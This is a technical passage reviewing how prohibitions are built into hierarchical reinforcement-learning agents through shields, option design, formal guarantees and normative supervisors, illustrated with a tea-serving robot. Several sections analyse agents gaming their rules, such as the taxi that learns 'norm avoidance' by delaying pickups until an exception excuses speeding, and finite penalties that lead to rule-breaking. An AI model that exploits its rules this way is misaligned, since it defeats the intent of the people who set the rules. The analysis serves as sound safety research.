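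Wrong rules are harder to detect. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield does not protect against a danger that is labelled harmless in its model. In the LogiCity program, stopping always counts as safe. If the owners of the serving robot copied that rule, halting with hot tea above the child would count as safe, even though the robot ought to move away.

The score also applies to only one controller. POS takes the options as given, and Ascari and colleagues leave learning them to future work. If an engineer retrains the controller, the critic's estimates describe the old one until the critic has learned from new runs.

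### When every option is unsafe

Because the reweighted probabilities must add up to one, only the ratios between scores affect the policy's choice. Suppose the scores in the earlier example fall from 0.95 and 0.10 to 0.095 and 0.010. The policy still chooses the options with probabilities of about 0.905 and 0.095, but the chance of a violation is now 91%. If every score is zero, the formula divides by zero. The neural critic in POS avoids this because its outputs never reach zero, but when they are all close to zero, the agent still picks among options that are nearly certain to break a rule.

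An option to wait would often solve this. LogiCity has a stop action that is always safe under the rules, but none of the four hand-made options is simply to stop. A designer who uses POS has to make sure the list of options always includes a safe one.

### What removing options would change

The multi-agent study *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that reweighting lets unsafe actions occur occasionally, and that agents can learn from them. A prohibition calls for something stricter. The obvious change is to enforce the threshold $\delta$ by deleting an option wherever its estimated safety is below $1 - \delta$. (Reweighting works more like a graded initiation set. Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues (2020), in *Options of Interest*, generalise initiation sets in a similar spirit, with an "interest function"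 for each option.)

A minimum safety of 0.9 removes the direct route in the first example and lowers the chance of a violation from 0.13 to 0.05. Over ten such choices, the chance of at least one violation falls from about 75% to 40%. The direct route stays unavailable however strongly the high-level policy favors it. Deletion is also easy to implement. Könighofer and colleagues note that a version of PPO accepts a list of forbidden actions.

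But deletion makes it harder to learn the scores. The tabular critic in POS starts with an estimate of 0.5 for every option. With a minimum of 0.9, the robot could not start any of them, so it would never collect the data to correct the estimates. The owners would need to train the critic in advance, or allow a trial period in which the robot may use skills that they might later forbid.

Deleting skills may also leave the agent with nothing to do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) avoids this with a relative threshold, which blocks an action only if its risk is more than a set multiple of the lowest available risk, so the safest action always remains available. If the robot's two skills have violation risks of 0.3 and 0.9, a limit of twice the lowest risk removes the second and permits the first, while an absolute limit of 0.1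 removes both. Owners who mean their rule as a prohibition will prefer the absolute limit, but then they need a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a predefined action such as braking, or the safest action available.

A stricter limit on risk can reduce reward even when safe options remain. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone in wind that sometimes blew it off course, with limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 on the risk of hitting a building within 20 steps. Lower limits led to fewer violations, but with a limit of 0 the drone took the longest route and earned less reward than with either of the looser limits.

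The risks that a limit allows at each choice also add up. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that makes four choices in a row, each between a safe action and one with a 10% risk of disaster, when the total risk must not exceed 10%. At every choice, a shield can allow the risky action on the assumption that the agent will play safe from then on. An agent that takes the risky action each time has a 34% chance of disaster.

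*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can fully solve this problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot starts in the hall or the kitchen, and in each room it can choose a safe skill or one that is certain to break a rule. The owners tolerate a total risk of 0.5. A policy that chooses the rule-breaking skill in only one room is within the limit, but a policy that chooses it in both always breaks a rule. When the robot is in the hall, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the kitchen, so it must either block a policy that is within the limit or let through one that isn't.

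Shields can still guarantee that the robot stays within the limit if they block some acceptable policies. One way is to track the risk taken so far, but then whether the robot may start a skill depends on its history as well as on the people in the room.

Reweighting or deleting a skill doesn't change how it moves the robot. If the only controller for carrying the cup goes straight over the child, a perfect critic can make the robot less likely to start it, or prevent it from starting, but can't make the robot go round the sofa instead.

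## Can the prohibition be built into the skill itself?

If the owners want their tea to go round the sofa, they need a controller that goes round it. An engineer can train the controller with the prohibition in mind, or restrict the commands it may send, and can then try to prove how it will behave. Training helps but can leave many unsafe steps, as it did with the ITES robots, whose training favoured controllers that a cost model rated as safe.

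### Things that must happen and things that must never happen

*The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides an instruction into two parts before any learning starts. What computer scientists call a liveness property covers what must happen, and a safety property covers what must never happen. In one example, a parent's errand is to go grocery shopping, pick up the kid and go home, without driving into the lake. The three tasks make up the liveness property, and staying out of the lake is the safety property.

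They write such instructions in linear temporal logic, which adds symbols for "eventually" (◇) and "always" (□) to ordinary logic. In their main test, a delivery truck on a grid has to visit $a$, then $b$, then $c$, return home to $h$, and always avoid obstacles, $o$:

$$\Diamond(a \land \Diamond(b \land \Diamond(c \land \Diamond h))) \land \Box\neg o.$$

Each place in the first part gets its own option, such as "get to $a$", which may start anywhere and stops when the truck arrives. The obstacles get no option and appear only in the reward, which is −1 for every move and a further −1,000 for a move into an obstacle. Each option's controller learns the route with the highest total reward, so the prohibition shapes every route.

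Software turns the first part of the formula into a finite automaton, a small diagram that records how much of the task is done. The high-level policy chooses options according to the truck's position and the automaton's state, which makes the skills easy to reuse. For a new task involving the same places, the planner finds the best sequence of options in 10 to 50 rounds of calculation, with no further driving.

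In the flat, the options would be "get the tea to the table" and "get back to the kitchen", and every step with a hot drink within 30 cm of a person would incur a cost. If the robot's state includes the child's position, the controller can learn to go round the sofa when the child is beside it. Probabilistic option shielding could only make the robot less likely to start the skill.

### What a finite penalty allows

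Araki and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their high-level policy earns as much as the best policy that chooses every single move, and satisfies the task specification. They meet these conditions by making every reward negative but finite, and ending an episode only when the agent reaches its goal. An agent that never arrives then loses points for ever, so any route that arrives is better than none. (Earning as much as the best policy also requires each goal to be a single state, which is impossible for a robot arm that moves continuously.)

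The "task specification" that the theorem covers is the list of things that must happen. If the only road to $b$ runs through an obstacle, the best policy is to drive through it. Araki and colleagues say in an appendix that breaking the rule carries a finite penalty and failing the task an infinite one. Their proof therefore guarantees that when a prohibition conflicts with the task, the best policy breaks the prohibition to complete the task.

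A finite penalty can also lead to a violation when avoiding one requires a long detour. With the penalties in the delivery test, crossing one obstacle square gives the truck a higher return than taking a detour more than 1,000 moves longer. But training episodes lasted only 100 steps, so no useful detour could be that long, and the penalty worked much like a prohibition.

For a robot that receives 50 commands a second, 1,000 steps are only 20 seconds. Carrying tea over the child for 40 commands would count against it as much as a detour of about 13 minutes, so the robot would go round. But it would cut into the edge of the 30 cm margin for one command if that saved 21 seconds.

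The designer can't fix this by making the penalty infinite without losing the proof. An agent with no route that obeys the rule would then lose infinitely many points whether it broke the rule or failed to arrive, so comparing the two losses would no longer guarantee that it arrives.

Araki and colleagues suggest that a designer who prefers to put safety first could end the episode at the first violation. With their rewards, that isn't enough, because every step subtracts a point and ending the episode stops the losses. A truck with no clean route scores better by driving into an obstacle, which loses about 1,000 points and ends the episode, than by staying out of the obstacle and losing points forever.

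For safety to come first, the penalty for a violation must exceed the total loss from never arriving. Discounting can achieve this by making that loss finite. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an endless series of −1 rewards adds up to only −100, so a truck facing a certain 1,000-point penalty does better by staying put. But discounting also removes the guarantee that the truck will arrive, because that guarantee relied on an infinite loss for never arriving. It also doesn't stop the truck from taking a small risk of hitting an obstacle to save a few moves.

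The experiments provide little evidence about any of this. Araki and colleagues measured success in all three settings by total reward, and the two settings with simulated robot arms had no obstacles to avoid.

### Manoeuvres with a limit on every command

An engineer can make the controller unable to request violations instead of penalizing them. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* does this for a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The researchers wrote a short list of options by hand.

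| Option | What it does | May start when | Stops when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | slows down as fast as the limits allow and tries to hold its position in the lane | always | one step has passed |
| Maintain | keeps the present speed and position | this is safe | one step has passed |
| Change speed | moves up or down to the next multiple of 2 m/s | the target is safe | the car reaches the target speed, or the target is no longer safe |
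| Change lane | steers to the next lane centre in about five seconds | the target is safe and the car is moving at 3 m/s or more | the car is centred or too slow, or the target is no longer safe |

"Safe" means that a braking criterion holds between the car and its neighbours:

$$\min\left(\Delta x,\ \Delta x + \frac{v_L^2}{2b} - \frac{v_F^2}{2b}\right) > \Delta x_{\text{safe}}.$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the gap between two vehicles, $v_L$ and $v_F$ are the speeds of the leader and the follower, $b$ is the hardest braking both can manage, and $\Delta x_{\text{safe}}$ is the smallest acceptable gap. A vehicle at speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop, so the gap must be at least $\Delta x_{\text{safe}}$ now and after both vehicles have braked to a halt.

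Suppose our car is doing 30 m/s, 60 m behind a car doing 20 m/s, and both can brake at 5 m/s². The leader would stop in 40 m and our car in 90 m, leaving a gap of 10 m, which is acceptable if the minimum is 5 m. With an initial gap of 50 m, the cars would touch.

The software applies the criterion before and during each manoeuvre. Beforehand, it models the car as jumping straight to its target speed and position while the other vehicles stay where they are, and it tests the states in between. If any state fails, the option is unavailable.

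While an option runs, the software uses the criterion to calculate how much the car may change its speed and its position across the road at that moment. It reduces any larger change to the limit. If the controller outputs a speed increase of 2 m/s and the limit is 0.5 m/s, the car's motion controllers receive 0.5 m/s. The software also repeats the first test at every step and ends the manoeuvre if the test fails. The emergency option may always start, so the high-level policy always has an option available.

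This is close to what the owners of the serving robot need. The rule applies at every step inside the skill, and no amount of reward can override it. But the protection depends on the assumptions behind the criterion. If the car in front brakes harder than assumed, at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m instead of 40, and the 60 m gap that passed the test is too short to prevent a crash.

The researchers trained three kinds of high-level policy over options. One ran a single option at a time, and another ran a speed option and a steering option together. The third, called hybrid, chose its speed from a continuous range and its lane changes from the list of options. The baseline policy set speed and position directly, without options. The researchers trained each method ten times.

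No trained policy caused a crash during training or evaluation, including the baseline, which had the same limits on its commands. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that options were needed to prevent crashes, because the limits were enough by themselves. The other vehicles in the simulator followed fixed rules, so the result is stronger evidence that the limits work under their assumptions than that they would work on a road.

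The options did improve how the car drove. With them, a lane change took about five seconds almost every time. The baseline's lane changes varied widely in length and were often too abrupt, although its training included a measure to smooth its driving. The hybrid policy also had the highest average reward during training and varied less between runs, though it took roughly 30% longer to train than the baseline. In later tests across a range of traffic conditions, all four learned policies performed similarly. The hybrid policy and the baseline did best in traffic denser than any they had trained on.

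### Does the car stay within its list of manoeuvres?

The introduction to the highway paper states that the car will "never perform any other (weird) manoeuvres than the predefined ones". If this were true, the options would be a complete list of what the car can do, and the car's owner could read that list to know what to expect.

The promise is partly true for steering, since a hand-written controller produces every sideways movement. It is false for speed under the hybrid policy, which sets a new target speed at every step. Even in steering, the safety test can end a lane change at any point and leave the car astride the line, although the list of manoeuvres includes no partial lane change. The next option may take the car back to the lane it came from, and a car that did this repeatedly would weave. When the researchers let the high-level policy interrupt its own options, it frequently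 abandoned lane changes.

Permitted manoeuvres can also add up to a forbidden act. A car that moves right, speeds up past a slower vehicle and moves back to the left has overtaken on the right, which is illegal in many countries. Every step may satisfy the braking criterion, which concerns only distances and speeds. Software limits protect the car from collisions, but the rule about keeping to the right is only a penalty in the reward, like those for driving at the wrong speed and drifting from the centre of the lane, so the car can still break that rule and incur the penalty.

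### Proving that a route is clean

A formal guarantee would cover situations that no test included. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) look for one in a world of connected rooms. For each room $R$ and exit direction $d$, they train a controller with a reach-avoid objective. A run succeeds only if its last state is an exit in that direction and none of its states is bad. This makes the path reading part of the skill's definition of success. A robot that reached the hall by carrying tea over the child would have failed at "get to the hall", whereas an option in the Logical Options Framework succeeds whenever it arrives.

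A high-level planner then chooses an exit for each room. For this it needs to know how likely each controller is to succeed, but a neural network is too large to analyse directly. Delgrange and colleagues therefore train a small, finite model of the room together with the controller, and calculate the probability of success in the model. Their theorem limits the error in that calculation:

$$|V - \bar{V}| \le \frac{L}{\xi\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

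$V$ is the true probability of success, discounted so that slower successes count for less, and $\bar{V}$ is the model's estimate of it. The transition loss $L$ measures the average error in the model's forecast of the next step, on a scale from 0 to 1. $\xi$ is the share of steps at which the simulation resets, so $1/\xi$ is the average length of an episode. Engineers can estimate $L$ and $\xi$ from samples, which gives a "probably approximately correct" guarantee that, with a probability they choose, the error stays within the calculated limit.

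The theorem therefore guarantees that the model's forecast is accurate. It still holds for a controller that enters a bad state in half its runs, provided the model predicts that rate. The planner can then avoid that controller if it has a better one.

The result also depends on several assumptions. The simulation of each room must always reset eventually, and the small model must classify every bad state and every exit correctly. Each room's training must also cover the situations the robot will meet when it enters from another room.

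### How errors add up across rooms

Even if every forecast is perfect, risk accumulates from room to room. The planner accounts for this by multiplying the rooms' success values along the route. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the product is exact if the values are, and that the planner needs to store only which way the robot entered its current room.

Forecasting errors are harder to control. The engineers train each room separately, but in use the other controllers determine where the robot enters and what it finds there. For the whole building, the limit on the error becomes

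$$\frac{L_{\text{entry}} + (\kappa/\xi_{\text{cont}})\,\bar{L}}{\xi\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

$\bar{L}$ is the average transition loss, weighted by how much the robot uses each controller, and $L_{\text{entry}}$ is the average error in forecasting how the robot enters a room. $\xi_{\text{cont}}$ is the smallest share of time, across controllers, that the robot spends neither leaving the room nor resetting. The formula averages over rooms, so extra rooms don't add terms, but longer journeys make $\xi$ smaller and the limit looser.

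The factor $\kappa$ accounts for the difference between training and use. It is the ratio of the frequencies in use and in training for the starting state where they differ most, raised to the power of the number of states. With only 100 states, a starting state that is 10% more common in use than in training makes $\kappa$ about 14,000.

In the experiments, the guarantee was too loose to be useful. The four controllers had measured losses between 0.48 and 0.78, and $\gamma$ was 0.99. Even for a single room, the limit on the error is then at least 48 times the average episode length, although $V$ and $\bar{V}$ can never differ by more than 1. A limit of 0.1 with 50-step episodes would require a loss of 0.00002.

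The measured loss overstates the true loss when the world is random. A perfect model of a coin toss has a measured loss of 0.5, because it gives each outcome a probability of only 50%. Some of the adversaries in the rooms moved randomly, so the models may be better than these figures suggest, but the guarantee can be based only on the measured figures.

In the tests, the agent had to reach a distant target in a grid of rooms, each 20 × 20 cells. With ordinary deep reinforcement learning, the agent learned to hit fewer adversaries but couldn't find the target, even in a building of nine rooms. The hierarchical system could find it, and used the same four controllers, one for each direction, in every room.

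| Rooms | Lives | Share of runs that reached the target | Discounted value forecast | Discounted value observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

Delgrange and colleagues describe the observed values as close to the forecasts. That is roughly fair for the first row, where the forecast is less than twice the observed value. But the forecast is more than 40 times the observed value in the second row and several hundred times the observed value in the last.

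The "lives" also weaken the requirement to avoid adversaries. The agent loses one life each time it runs into an adversary, and it fails only when it has none left. An agent with three lives can therefore run into two adversaries and still count as successful. If the adversaries were people and the agent were carrying tea, the 70% success rate could include runs with two breaches. With one life, the goal is a real prohibition, and the agent achieved it in 55% of runs.

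### Is a hierarchy safe if every part is?

The hope behind much of this work is that if every part of a hierarchy respects the safety conditions, the entire hierarchy "would automatically be safe in behaviour", as Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2021) write in *Safe option-critic*. Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2019) have a similar idea in *DynoPlan*, that the region in which an option operates inherits the safety constraints of the option's controller.

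One version of the claim is easy to prove. Suppose that every option, started anywhere in its initiation set, takes only green (permitted) steps and stops only in a state where some option may start. Suppose also that the robot begins in such a state and does nothing except run options. Its first option then takes only green steps and stops where a second may start, the second does the same, and so on, so the robot never takes a red step. The proof relies on where options start and stop, and on the robot doing nothing else, as well as on each option taking only green steps.

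All the options have to obey the same norm. The robot in *DynoPlan* assembles gears and has two skills for bringing its left arm towards its right. One moves the arm quickly, and the other moves it cautiously and avoids coming near people. Both can start from any arm position. If each skill inherits only the constraints of its own controller, how close the robot may come to a person depends on which skill the high-level policy picks.

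The hand-overs between skills have to be safe as well. Suppose "pick up the cup" ends with the arm still swinging, but an engineer trained and tested "carry the cup to the table" only from a standstill. Each skill is safe when it starts as intended, but the tea spills when the robot switches from one to the other. This is also why Delgrange and colleagues need their assumption about what training covers. The highway car has some protection because its software tests each option again before starting it, and because the emergency option can start from any state.

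Running two safe options at once raises a similar problem. When the highway car may change speed and lane together, the test for the speed option assumes the car stays in its lane, and the test for the lane option assumes it keeps its speed. Neither test covers the car arriving in the new lane at the new speed. The software repeats the tests and limits the commands at every step, which may be why no crash occurred, but the first two tests don't establish that the combination is safe.

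The proof also works only for norms that concern single steps. The serving robot's "wait" skill lasts five seconds, so running it once cannot break a rule against standing in a doorway for more than ten minutes. The robot breaks the rule if it waits there 121 times in a row, although each wait is acceptable by itself.

The general version of the Logical Options Framework can handle such rules. A second automaton tracks the safety rule, for example by counting how long the robot has been in the doorway. Each controller uses the automaton's state, and when one option ends, the next receives the current count. But then whether "wait" is safe depends on how long the robot has already been in the doorway. After nine minutes and 58 seconds, the controller that runs next has to move the robot out.

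### What Safe Option-Critic trains

The method in *Safe option-critic* doesn't test the claim about parts and wholes, because it enforces no prohibition in any part. It trains options to make the agent's results more predictable. The objective is to maximise

$$J = E\big[Q(s_0, o_0) - \psi\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta \mid s_0, o_0)\big],$$

where $Q$ is the expected total reward from the first state and option. The temporal-difference error $\delta$ is the gap between the agent's estimate of its future reward before a step and its revised estimate after it. The weight $\psi$ sets how much the agent should sacrifice for predictability.

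Jain and colleagues tested the method in a four-room grid with a patch of frozen squares that they call unsafe. Stepping on a frozen square gives a random reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 15, while an ordinary square always gives 0. With $\psi = 0.1$, the agent mostly took the hallway that avoids the patch, so it visited the frozen squares less often and its returns varied less.

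The objective doesn't rule out such visits, and the results depend on "unsafe" meaning "variable". If each frozen square always deducted exactly 10 points, the deduction would add no variance of its own, and only the ordinary loss of reward would discourage the agent. Similarly, if the serving robot's reward doesn't change when it passes tea over a child, doing so adds nothing to the penalty.

The method can be useful for other purposes. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, a weight of 0.10 raised the average score from 2,285 to 2,711 and made the scores more consistent. But in another game, Q*bert, raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.15 cut the average from 17,642 to 1,478. The researchers chose the weight by how well the agent played, which has no clear connection to how strictly it should obey a rule.

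The penalty also affects only part of the hierarchy. It changes how the controllers learn, but not the rule for learning when to stop an option. The derivation assumes that each option takes care of its own safety. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018) acknowledge in *Safe Option-Critic*, the earlier version of the work, that the penalty covers only the first state and option, and that every option is available in every state. Restricted initiation sets would help make hand-overs safe, but they leave these to future work.

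### Where the prohibition ends up

In the systems that do address forbidden states, the prohibition is a constraint on states, separate from the options, which specify what the agent is to do. The delivery truck's options are named after places to reach, and the obstacles are a condition on the squares it crosses. The highway car's braking criterion applies equally to a policy without options. In the building, each controller has an exit to reach and a separate set of bad states to avoid.

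This division suits the two kinds of instruction. Bringing someone tea has a beginning and an end, as an option does, but keeping hot tea away from people has to continue through every skill, including "return to the kitchen" if the robot might be carrying back a half-full cup.

Adding a prohibition therefore takes more work than adding a task. If the owners want the robot to visit familiar places in a new order, the Logical Options Framework needs only the short calculation described above. If they get a dog and want the 30 cm rule to cover it, an engineer has to retrain the options. Araki and colleagues explain that a goal belongs to one state, while a forbidden condition may hold in many, so a new prohibition can change the best route to every goal. The highway car's hand-written controllers make this easier because an engineer can change the limits on their commands without retraining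 them, although the high-level policy may then need more training.

All three designs also need a way to identify forbidden states. Araki and colleagues assume a labelling function that says which propositions are true in each state, Delgrange and colleagues assume that their small model never misclassifies a bad state, and the highway simulator supplies the distances between cars. In a real flat, software would have to work out from camera images that the cup is hot and that a child is underneath it. Software that could do this reliably enough to train or limit a controller could also monitor the robot and report what it had done.

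## Can forbidden acts be recognised in the behaviour instead of in the choice of skill?

The main alternative to writing norms over options is to use a rule or a trained classifier that identifies what act a stretch of behaviour amounts to, and to apply the prohibition to that act. Monitoring software could then report that the serving robot had carried hot tea over the child, whichever skill was running at the time. The owners don't need a separate skill for everything they might want to forbid.

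*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) formalises the idea in a setting named after a science-fiction device for keeping robots obedient. The agent learns from one set of features of the world, and the authority restraining it uses another set to write the rules. For example, a robot could learn from joint positions and camera images, while its owners write rules only about drinks, people and distances.

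### Rules about what counts as what

Such a system needs two kinds of norm. A regulative norm permits, forbids or requires something. A constitutive norm defines something, usually in the form "in context $c$, $A$ counts as $B$". The owners' rule about tea could become one norm of each kind:

- **Constitutive:** holding a cup of liquid hotter than 50 °C less than 30 cm from a person counts as carrying a hot drink close to someone.
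- **Regulative:** carrying a hot drink close to someone is forbidden.

The constitutive norm links a description that software can measure to the description in the prohibition. Both descriptions may be true of the same trip with the cup. If the owners get a dog, they can add that the dog counts as a person for this purpose, without changing the prohibition.

Constitutive norms also help with exceptions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a ban on proceeding at a red light, with permission to turn right if it is safe. Software can't identify the permission as an exception to the ban without a rule that turning right counts as proceeding. It also needs a rule about what counts as unsafe, such as moving within a metre of another object.

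### Checking each move with a theorem prover

In 2021, Neufeld and three colleagues introduced the normative supervisor, a module that applies such rules to a learning agent. Suppose a simplified serving robot can only move left, move right or wait, and is holding hot tea with the child on its left.

A labelling function first lists the propositions that are true in the present state, such as "the cup is hot" and "a child is on the left". The supervisor combines these facts with the norms to form a theory in defeasible deontic logic, in which some rules hold only if nothing overrides them. For example, permission to hand tea to someone who has asked for it would override the ban on bringing it close to them. The theorem prover SPINdle then derives conclusions from the theory. If moving left is forbidden, these include $+\partial_O \neg \text{left}$, which means that the obligation not to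 move left is provable and no other rule defeats it.

The 2021 supervisor blocked forbidden moves while the agent was running. In the 2022 work, Neufeld also used the prover's conclusions to punish the agent during training:

$$R_{\mathcal{N}}(s,a) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } Th(s,\mathcal{N}) \vdash +\partial_O \neg a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $Th(s,\mathcal{N})$ is the theory built from state $s$ and the set of norms $\mathcal{N}$. The norm applies to a single primitive action in a state and does not involve options.

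The agent estimates its future punishments and its future reward separately. Neufeld proves that the size of the punishment doesn't affect which policies minimise violations, because changing it only rescales the total punishment. But the agent still has to weigh violations against reward. One version adds the two estimates together, with a weight on violations that has to be large enough. Another first finds the actions with the fewest expected violations and then picks the most rewarding of these, so extra reward never leads it to choose an action with more expected violations.

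Neufeld tested both versions on a small game of Pac-Man, in which eating a special pellet makes a ghost "scared" and lets Pac-Man eat it for 200 points. The norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent. They stated that eating a person is not benevolent, that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and that moving into a scared ghost's cell counts as eating it. Both versions learned the same behaviour. These are the results over 1,000 games:

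| Training | Supervisor blocks forbidden moves? | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishments | no | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| No punishments | yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| Punishments | no | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Punishments | yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The agent won many fewer games when its moves were blocked and it had not been trained to expect this. Neufeld compares this to a car that learns a road is private only when it gets there, and has to turn back. With training alone, the agent still ate about one ghost in every seven games. Combining training with blocking worked best.

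The best agents ate one ghost, which shows a limit of judging actions in advance. Pac-Man collided with the ghost just as he ate the special pellet. The ghost was not yet scared when Pac-Man chose the move, so the move didn't count as eating a ghost.

Neufeld found a different problem in a larger maze, after adding a permission to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. The supervisor could tell the ghosts apart, but the learning agent's features recorded only how many were nearby, so the agent went on avoiding both. When Neufeld gave it a separate feature for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and only 0.020 orange ones. So the authority can use different features from the agent's, as De Giacomo and colleagues proposed, but the agent can learn only the distinctions its own features capture.

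Predicting which moves will lead to a forbidden act is also harder than recognising the act afterwards. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, rebuilt the supervisor using a different kind of logic program. The new version was about a third faster, and Pac-Man ate slightly fewer ghosts. But they had to replace the ban on eating ghosts with bans on particular moves, worked out from where a scared ghost could be relative to Pac-Man. They note that a duty such as keeping a child dry would be harder still, because the child can get wet without the agent doing anything.

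Pac-Man has five possible moves, and the 2022 supervisor's theory includes a rule for each pair stating that the agent can't make both at once. A robot arm has a continuum of motor commands, so nobody could write a rule for every pair or test the commands one by one.

### From single moves to histories

Later work moved away from the theorem prover. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapted the restraining bolt to norms by punishing violations. The original bolt rewarded compliance, which can encourage an agent to prolong its run and collect rewards for obeying a norm that doesn't currently apply.

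These normative restraining bolts attach norms to histories. A formula in temporal logic describes a violation, and software turns it into an automaton that reads the labels as they arrive. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), a simulated merchant who leaves home must reach the market before sunset. The formula for a violation is

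$$\Diamond(\text{at home} \land (\neg\text{at market}\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{sunset})),$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ means "until". The merchant must also avoid dangerous areas, but the deadline has priority. The trained merchant crossed the one dangerous area that blocked the way to the market and avoided another, although the route through it offered more goods to sell. The method guarantees the fewest expected violations in order of priority, with later violations counting for less. It is expensive, however. Finding the right punishments for these two norms on a small map took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

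The newest version, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026), trains neural networks and finds suitable punishments by trial and error. It also drops strict priority, because a self-driving car that always put avoiding collisions first would never drive.

In a Pac-Man maze with two ghosts, agents without norms ate about 3.65 ghosts per game. Agents that learned from images of the game under a ban on eating ghosts ate fewer than one per 1,000 games, and still won 88% of the time. These agents still needed a labelling function, because they also received the state of each automaton, which depends on labels such as "eats the blue ghost". Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that having such a function would be a strong assumption in many real-world problems, and suggest that object detection could supply the labels. They use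 only regulative norms, so the labelling function alone determines what counts as eating a ghost.

### A norm on the whole policy

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025), a norm applies to the agent's whole policy. The method uses a logic of agency known as stit logic, short for "seeing to it that", which concerns what an agent's choices bring about. The content of an obligation is a statement about probabilities, such as

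$$P_{\geq 0.85}(\neg\text{hazard}\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{goal}).$$

This requires the agent to have at least a 0.85 probability of reaching the goal without first entering a hazard. Probabilistic model checking calculates that probability from the policy and the environment's transition probabilities, which must be known.

No single run can violate such a norm. As with a threshold on leakage probability, the serving robot could satisfy it and still carry tea over the child on one trip in ten. Makarova and Abbas say that engineers often derive such thresholds from the failure rates of a system's components, which makes the number less arbitrary.

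Makarova and Abbas's algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the norm and tries to improve its reward one state at a time. In each state it considers only actions that would keep the probability at 0.85 or more if the agent followed its current policy afterwards. They offer a proof that, without random exploration, the final policy satisfies the norm and can't be improved by changing one action.

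The proof has a gap when an action can lead back to the same state. Suppose the current policy always gets the robot safely from the hall to the table. Another action enters a hazard 10% of the time and otherwise returns the robot to the hall. The test gives that action a score of 0.9, so the algorithm may adopt it if the action earns more reward. But the new policy repeats the action whenever the robot returns to the hall, so the robot is certain to enter the hazard eventually.

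The experiments used two tiny environments, with four and six states. In the larger one, under a formula like the one above, the algorithm without exploration stopped at a policy that satisfied the norm but earned less than the maximum reward. With random exploration, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

### Judging the state the agent reaches

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents a pipeline, π-NoCCHIO, that attaches norms to the state an action leads to. It would therefore detect the violation when Pac-Man eats a ghost by accident, as long as the new state records that he ate it.

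After each action during training, the software turns the new state into facts. It can use numerical thresholds, hand-written functions or a separate AI model, such as an image classifier. Constitutive norms then turn the facts into arguments about whether each prohibition applies. The arguments come from "avatars", sets of rules that represent stakeholders' views.

In Alcaraz's example, a self-driving taxi has stopped on a city road, where stopping is forbidden. The taxi company's avatar supplies an exception for taxis. The police avatar defeats the exception with the argument that a car park within 40 metres has at least ten free spaces. The prohibition therefore applies, and the taxi receives a punishment of −1. As in Neufeld's work, the agent estimates violations and reward separately, and minimises violations first.

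Alcaraz tested the system on a 10 × 10 grid with rules against speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the taxi had learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. In another version, with no time penalty until the taxi had a passenger, it learned to wait for the evening before picking one up. The rules counted any evening trip with a passenger as late, and being late excused speeding.

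Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The software correctly recorded no violation of its rules, but one constitutive norm was faulty because it used the time of day as a stand-in for lateness. The serving robot's owners could make a similar mistake if they allowed close passes whenever the tea had been waiting for ten minutes. The robot might then learn to leave the tea in the kitchen until the exception applied.

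### What the labels have to get right

In all of these experiments the simulator could supply correct labels, but software in a real flat would make mistakes. Suppose it checks the scene at every command and wrongly reports a hot drink close to a person in 0.1% of checks. If the errors are independent, 63% of harmless 1,000-step trips will include at least one false alarm. An engineer can fix this by requiring five positive checks in a row, which takes a tenth of a second. But that doesn't help if the software labels the child as a cushion, because the same error may then last for the whole trip.

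Boundaries cause trouble even when the software identifies everything correctly. Suppose its distance estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 cm. It will wrongly report a breach in about a quarter of checks when the cup is 32 cm from the child, and miss a breach in about a quarter when the cup is 28 cm away. The owners can set the software's limit at 36 cm, which reduces the misses at 30 cm to about 2%, but then the robot has to avoid some places where it is allowed to go. People also disagree about borderline cases, but they can argue about them afterwards, whereas software needs numerical limits for "close" and "hot" in advance.

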